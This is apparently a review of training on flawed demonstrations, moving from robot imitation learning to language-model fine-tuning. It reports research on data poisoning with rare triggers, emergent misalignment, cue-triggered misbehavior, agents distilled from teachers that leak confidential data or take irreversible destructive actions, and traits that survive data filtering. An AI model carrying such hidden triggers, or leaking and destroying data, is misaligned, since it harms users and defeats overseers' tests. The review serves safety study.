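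In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and lift it to a target. The researchers added noise to each recorded situation and action with a probability of 20%. Ordinary behavioral cloning succeeded 44% of the time when trained on the noisy data and 91% when trained on the repaired data.

Chen and colleagues also measured how the filter's strictness affects the success rate. The rate was 54% when they trusted 90% of the data and 91% when they trusted half, but it fell to 33% when they trusted 40% and to 3% when they trusted 30%. They note that grasping takes up few entries but is essential to the task, so a filter that removes rare entries can remove the skill itself. They designed their isolation score partly to avoid this.

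The repair would miss the skipped stop because its filter checks situations and actions separately. "Blind corner" and "drive on" are both common in the log, and only the combination is wrong. Chen and colleagues say that their method doesn't address demonstrations that are uncorrupted but poor, and the operator's skips are of that kind.

### Using flawed data for part of the training

Diffusion policies, which refine noise into actions, can also make partial use of flawed demonstrations. At high noise levels, the policy determines the overall plan, such as which way to go around an obstacle, and at low levels it refines the details. *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, by Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), uses good demonstrations at every noise level and flawed ones only at high levels, low levels or both. An inexperienced operator's recordings, used at high levels, could then teach the plan without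 the clumsy movements. Recordings of a different task, used at low levels, could teach grasping without the wrong goal.

Adding noise to the actions makes flawed and good data harder to tell apart. If all the actions lie within a range of width D and the noise has standard deviation σ, the noise multiplies the total variation distance between the two kinds of data by at most D/(2σ). When σ is five times D, at most a tenth of the original distance remains.

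Wei and colleagues argue that throwing away flawed data is wasteful. In their tests, adding jerky demonstrations improved the policy without making its movements jerky. On Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from many robots, their method for using flawed data performed up to 33% better than training on the good and flawed data together.

The method requires knowing which dataset is good and which features of the other are flawed. Skipping a stop is a flaw in the plan, so using the operator's log only at high noise levels would preserve that flaw. Using it only at low noise levels might be safer, if the truck learned when to stop from a separate set of careful demonstrations.

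### What the experiments measured

| Source | Flaws in the training data | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Agia and colleagues | Successful runs, some clumsy or using a fragile strategy | Task success |
| Lee and colleagues | Failures in a third to a half of runs | Task success |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Successful runs of varying smoothness | Task success |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 20% of actions random or extreme | Reward |
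| Sagheb and Losey | Ordinary human errors, or added noise | Reward, task success or puck hits |
| Chen and colleagues | Noise in 20% or 40% of situations and actions | Task success or reward |

These experiments concern generally poor or noisy demonstrations rather than rare unsafe actions. Wei and colleagues, for example, worked with noisy movements, simulator errors and data from other tasks. The results also don't separate safety from performance. Sagheb and Losey came closest to measuring safety, using a simulated intersection where two cars had to avoid a collision, but they reported total reward rather than the number of crashes. A filter that raises task success from 68% to 88% may have removed many bad grasps without affecting an unsafe action that occurs once in 1,000 decisions. Filtering trajectories written by AI models has the same problem if the filter checks only whether the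 task succeeded.

### Habits that look normal

Methods that treat the majority action as correct can make a habitual mistake more common in the data. At the dock late in the shift, the log contains 100 mistaken skips and 25 correct stops. A filter that removes the less common action deletes the stops, which raises the local mistake rate from 80% to 100%. A cloned policy that samples its actions would then never stop there, instead of stopping one time in five.

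Checking outcomes doesn't solve this, because if the crossing was empty every time, all 100 skips happened in successful runs. Trusted examples help only if they include careful passes through the dock at that time of day, and if someone has checked more than whether the pallets were delivered.

A written rule can find mistakes that these filters miss. If the log records position and speed, a short program can list every blind corner that the truck passed without stopping. Its accuracy depends on the sensors rather than on how common the mistake is, so it finds habitual mistakes as easily as occasional ones. But someone has to know the rule and state it precisely, and the program detects only violations of that rule.

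Once the skips are known, changing the recorded action from "drive on" to "stop" preserves more information than deleting the entry. Deletion leaves 25 examples of the late-shift dock, all of them stops, while correction leaves 125. If the operator had skipped the stop there every time, deletion would leave no examples, and the learner would have to extrapolate from other situations.

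## Language models trained on examples that include bad actions

Suppose the warehouse keeps its log in words, recording at each corner where the truck was, what it carried and what the operator did. A company could train a language model further on those entries and let it direct the trucks. Further training on chosen examples is called fine-tuning, and it is behavior cloning in which each action is the next token. A demonstration can also be a recorded answer to a customer or a recorded run of an AI agent, which lists an instruction, the agent's calls to software tools and the results.

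The demonstrator is now often another AI model. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, notes that examples written by models are cheap and easy to control. In agent distillation, developers train a smaller, cheaper student model on runs from a capable teacher model. One teacher may write every example in the dataset, so its habits can affect all of them. Models can also imitate without further training. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, found that several leading models chose a harmful action in 91% to 98% of cases when the prompt described three earlier harmful actions and included an instruction to stay consistent with them.

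### The number of bad examples or their share

Language models can learn bad behavior from examples that make up a tiny share of their training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which an unwanted behavior followed a rare cue. Models of every size learned the behavior from 250 documents but not from 100.

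Because larger models train on more text, the 250 bad documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of bad examples still largely determined whether the model learned the behavior.

The difference between overall and local mistake rates explains why. No clean document contained the cue, so the local rate, meaning the behavior's rate in text with the cue, was 100%. Adding clean text lowers the overall rate but not the local one. It also does little to counter the behavior during training, because an example mainly changes the model's probabilities in similar situations. Each of the 250 documents therefore had about the same effect whether the model trained on 12 billion tokens or 260 billion.

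The operator's habit at the loading dock works the same way. Recording ten million more corners elsewhere would leave its local rate at 80%, but recording 375 late-shift stops at the dock would lower it to 20%.

Clean data counteract random mistakes by showing the correct action in similar situations. A truck operator who occasionally fails to stop at a corner does so at corners that look like thousands of others where the truck stopped. Adding enough correct stops to double the number of examples at such corners halves the rate of mistakes in the log. Someone who plants bad examples on purpose can choose a cue that appears in no clean example and pair it with the same response every time. Accidental mistakes usually have no common cue, and in tasks with many possible actions they may not produce the same wrong action.

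The figure of 250 documents is therefore more relevant to a consistent habit in an unusual situation, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, an AI teacher that deletes backups whenever a disk is full would produce such a pattern by accident. The figure does not show how many slips a model can tolerate.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviors and didn't examine whether those behaviors would survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior, even though that text didn't contain the cue.

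### When bad examples change behavior elsewhere

Imitation theory predicts that a model will copy a bad action in the situation where it saw that action. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a more surprising effect, known as emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment, defines it as an increase in misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training examples. The definition excludes changes that merely reflect a loss of ability.

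In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice to find the cause of its misbehavior. They identified patterns that had become stronger, including one they named the toxic persona because it was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehavior.

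Language models trained on examples of bad actions can also learn behavior that the examples never showed. One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Acting as a bad character makes the bad examples more probable, which lowers the training loss, but the model then also takes on the character's other behavior.

A simplified calculation shows why the share of bad examples could matter. Suppose the model assigns probabilities to two possible authors for the whole dataset, a careful one who gives bad answers 1% of the time and a malicious one who does so 90% of the time. Each bad answer adds log 90, or 4.5 nats, of evidence for the malicious author, and each good answer subtracts log 9.9, or 2.3 nats. The malicious author becomes the better explanation when more than about 34% of the answers are bad. If the careful author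 errs 10% of the time instead, the threshold is 50%. In both cases, the careful author is by far the better explanation when one answer in 1,000 is bad.

### The share at which wider misbehavior appears

Several experiments have measured this threshold in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues trained it on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers to the same kinds of question. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) did the same with different subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used good examples that differed from the bad ones in subject or format. The last column of the table shows results on ordinary questions unrelated to the training examples.

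| Source | Bad examples | Good examples | Wider misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Appears at 25% bad examples |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | Mild at 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong financial advice | Correct financial advice | None at 50%; in 5% to 9.5% of answers at 75%; in 22.5% to 38.9% at 90% |
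| Ouyang and colleagues | Faulty code | Correct code | None up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful chat | In less than 0.4% of answers up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Poisonous fish recipes | Safe recipes without fish | None up to 30% |

The researchers used different questions and grading rules, so these thresholds aren't fixed properties of the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also notes that a reported rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup. None of the experiments used a share of bad examples as low as one in 1,000, which would be six in a set of 6,000.

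Internal measurements can detect a change before behavioral tests do. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic persona became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still passed the behavioral tests. Wang and colleagues also warn that shares below 25% aren't necessarily safe, because much smaller shares of deliberately planted examples had changed models in earlier work.

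Ouyang and colleagues also tested each model on the subject it was trained on. They asked it roughly 100 questions, and another language model graded the answers. The table shows how many answers were poor or dangerous after training with obviously wrong examples.

| Share of wrong examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
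| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The original GPT-4o gave four poor or dangerous answers to the programming questions, and the model trained with 10% incorrect data gave three. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that even 10% incorrect data causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety.

The jump above 50% may partly reflect Ouyang and colleagues' decision to test the models at temperature 0. At that setting, a model always picks the most likely next token, which suppresses minority mistakes. The same models might have made more mistakes at the 10% and 25% levels if they had sampled their answers. The comparison with a single choice at a corner is only approximate, though, because an answer has many tokens.

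### Misbehavior that needs a cue

The low rates in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments were misleading, because the models trained on insecure code and chat misbehaved often when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Some misbehavior appeared even with 5% insecure code.

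Local rates may also help explain why GPT-4o's rate hardly changed between 20% and 90% insecure code. In every mixture, all the programming examples were insecure and all the chat examples were helpful, so adding chat taught the model to behave well in chat without contradicting what it had learned about programming. The larger increase in GPT-4.1 shows that the overall share of insecure code can still matter.

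The recipe experiment shows the same effect with less obvious cues. A model trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when the questions were reworded to mention the sea or fishing. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned. The misbehavior extended beyond poisoning fish recipes, but only to related contexts.

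A fine-tuned model that directs forklifts could therefore pass a general safety test and still misbehave when a request looks like a late-shift log entry. Testers need to include prompts that resemble the suspect part of the training data, even if the questions are unrelated to driving.

### Removing the harmful steps from agent runs

Developers often filter an AI teacher's runs for unsafe actions before training a student. Dixit tested whether this is enough, using Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model. The experiment compared four datasets of about 1,000 runs, or a similar amount of text:

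- Adversarial runs, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote records of an agent doing ordinary office or technical tasks but including some harmful steps, such as stopping another program or using resources without permission.
- The same runs after Gemini had removed the harmful steps.
- Runs of similar tasks that Gemini had written as harmless from the start.
- Examples from ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use records that served as a control.

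Dixit also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a set of harmless examples from the same tasks and instructions. Dixit then ran each fine-tuned model 1,000 times in a simulated situation where it could leak confidential information.

| Training data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None, original model | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless runs by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless runs by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Adversarial runs with harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
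| Adversarial runs | 24.9% |

Filtering made almost no difference. Given the margin of error with 1,000 trials per model, it may have reduced leaking by up to about four percentage points, but models trained on the filtered runs still leaked far more than models trained on runs written as harmless. Dixit concludes that the tendency to misbehave is spread throughout the runs rather than concentrated in the harmful steps.

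Training on Gemini's harmless runs also raised leaking by 10.9 points, more than half of the 20.3-point increase from the adversarial runs. The harm in the original runs can't explain that part of the increase. Claude's harmless runs raised leaking by 6.4 points, so the choice of teacher had a modest effect.

The filtering could have left traces of the harmful steps. Dixit instructed Gemini to remove checks of permissions and available resources along with the harmful actions, but to leave the list of available tools unchanged. A filtered run could therefore show an agent that had a tool for checking permissions and never used it. Dixit didn't test this explanation, but suggests that the trait might lie in the names of tools or the order of the agent's actions, and leaves the question to later work.

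The result is limited because Dixit tested only one student model and used a single prompt for the leaking test. The training runs also contained no written reasoning, unlike those of most deployed agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the outputs, although a Gemini judge found a similar gap between the two teachers. The misbehavior was also narrow. Blackmail rates stayed below 3% for every model, and tests found no scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own goals) before or after training. The scheming tests used 100 trials, so a true rate of up to about 3% could have gone undetected.

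General safety benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because scores on tests of toxicity, bias, truthfulness and dangerous knowledge worsened by similar amounts after training on any of the datasets, including ToolACE.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. In their experiments, a teacher with a particular preference generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them acquired the preference. This worked mainly when both models had started from the same base model.

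Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a version of this effect that also works when the teacher and student models come from different families. They instructed a teacher to favor a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to mention or praise the subject. Students trained on the remaining answers still tended to name that subject as their favorite.

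None of 11 methods for cleaning the training data consistently prevented student models from learning their teachers' traits. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 learned from a Gemma 3 teacher that favored Ronald Reagan. The student named Reagan in 80% of its answers when researchers removed a random tenth of the data, 64% when a language model told exactly what to look for filtered the data, and 60% when a model paraphrased every answer. Students trained on clean data almost never named the subjects the teachers favored. One filter, which had the unusual advantage of being trained on examples of the flawed data, did eliminate one of the four traits in a smaller student.

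In these experiments, the share of flawed examples mattered more than their number. A dataset with 2,000 flawed and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 flawed and 6,000 clean. Draganov and colleagues contrast this with Souly and colleagues' result. The two results are compatible if clean examples weaken a behavior only in the situations they cover. Here the flawed and clean answers responded to similar requests and no rare cue separated them, so adding clean answers diluted the trait.

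Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied an unsafe action rather than a preference. Their teacher tended to choose irreversible actions, such as deleting a file when it could have archived it. It produced 400 runs on tasks that didn't call for deletion, and the researchers discarded every run that mentioned deletion or a similar action. They then gave the students ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

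Students of the biased teacher chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase did not come from the teacher's bias, because students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks also chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials. In a more realistic test, where agents could investigate before acting, 33.9% of runs by the biased teacher's students ended in irreversible destruction, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 5.4% for students of the teacher trained on harmless tasks.

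When the researchers ran the same training method three times, the first-action rates varied greatly, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Dixit's comparison uses one fine-tuned model per dataset, so some of its differences could also reflect chance in training. The 1,000 trials measure each model's behavior precisely but don't show how much the results would change with another training run.

The filter may have passed on information through which runs it removed. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's runs but almost none of the control teachers', so the biased teacher's students saw an unusual selection of tasks. Inspecting individual runs can't reveal this selection, because each remaining run is harmless. When Dang and colleagues added a language model to check the remaining data, it removed one run in 1,200 and the effect didn't decrease. But selection can't be the whole explanation,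 because the trait also passed to larger students when the filter had kept most of the data.

Another possible explanation is that training on a teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, so the student also picks up behavior that the text doesn't show. This fits pairs that share a base model. For pairs from different model families, Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between writing styles and particular subjects.

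These results mean a log with no unsafe actions doesn't guarantee a safe student when the demonstrator is an AI model. But the teachers had strong biases. Dang and colleagues trained theirs until it deleted things in more than 80% of relevant tasks, and Draganov and colleagues instructed theirs to favor a subject throughout. The experiments don't show whether students would learn a tendency that appears once in 1,000 decisions from filtered data. In one test, the teacher was destructive mainly when it saw a particular phrase, and its students didn't inherit the habit. That teacher had learned the habit only weakly, so a stronger one might still transfer.

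Testing the teacher and student directly therefore usefully supplements filtering. Dang and colleagues recommend using ambiguous tasks because explicit rules can hide the tendency. Their students nearly always obeyed when a task forbade destruction.

### Training less, or training again

Developers can limit the spread of misbehavior without removing the bad examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the demonstrated task before they begin to misbehave elsewhere, so stopping training early can teach the task without the wider misbehavior. Developers can't inspect GPT-4o's intermediate versions, so the researchers instead lowered its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 0.03 times the standard value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance. In the insecure-code experiments, however, the task is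 itself the bad action, so a model that keeps nearly all its task performance still writes insecure code.

Further training on good examples can reverse the wider misbehavior, especially when they are correct examples of the original task. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples in each. Secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. After longer retraining, the model trained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice.

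Hidden cues can still trigger bad behavior after such repairs. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 helpful chat examples, after which the models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When told to answer as Python code, they gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, a large improvement but still about four times the rate at which the forklift operator skipped stops.

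### Changing the instructions

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but changes the instructions that come before them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behavior during training and leave it out when people use the model. For instance, to stop a model from learning to write code that works only on the supplied tests, they ask for such code in the training prompts. The model can then learn to produce the behavior when asked instead of by default. They found that prompts that elicited the behavior more strongly before training were better at preventing the model from learning it.

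The remedy gives the bad action its own cue, so that the action is common when the cue is present and the model's behavior elsewhere changes less. The same mechanism lets a model learn a planted behavior from a few documents. The risk is that the cue will appear again and trigger the bad action.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 in which the model adopted the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question asked for an unusual answer format. The bad examples made up about 3% of the dataset. When asked its name in that format, the model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers. The researchers then inoculated ten models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without the instruction at test time, four of them never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so in at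 most 1% of answers. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%.

Similar wording could also trigger the persona, even with the opposite meaning, as an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters did in some models. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona completely, except under instructions very close to the original. Because the exact wording matters so much, developers have to test for cues they didn't intend.

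A legitimate reason for the bad examples can become a cue for misaligned behavior. After training on data in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, GPT-4.1 behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a prompt mentioned preparing class materials and was formatted like the training data. The same training had almost no such effect on GPT-4o.

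Training a model on its own answers can reduce the problem. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. They then tested the models on other topics using the same instruction. A model trained on its own wrong answers gave misaligned responses 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for one trained on another model's answers. The benefit wasn't consistent across models. Including the teacher's written reasoning in the examples also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

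*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests an additional step aimed at the cue. After inoculation, developers record the model's answers without the special instruction, then train it to give the same answers with the instruction restored.

### Labels with no other meaning

Ordinary words can resemble later prompts by accident, so in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a new token as the label, adding it to the vocabulary of a model with 120 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly when this label is present but behave normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 labeled examples of risky medical, financial and sports advice, and tested it without the label.

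The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a control without the explanatory documents. Misbehavior on other subjects fell from 41% to 17%. The model still learned harmless features of the examples, such as answering in German when the risky advice was in German. Deleting the examples would have removed these features along with the bad advice.

The method isn't reliable yet. Its good results did not hold consistently for related models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in training could bring back misbehavior even without the label. Standard inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than this method did, had a similar effect on wider misbehavior, and better preserved the harmless features.

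Mistakes were far more concentrated in the data for all these experiments than in the forklift operator's log. An instruction to skip stops would be wrong for 999 out of 1,000 entries, so attaching it to the entire log would mostly teach the model to ignore it. The company could attach it only to the skips, but it would have to find them first, and then it could just correct them. A looser instruction, such as "the operator sometimes misses a stop", would fit the whole log but do little to keep the model from learning the skips as normal driving.
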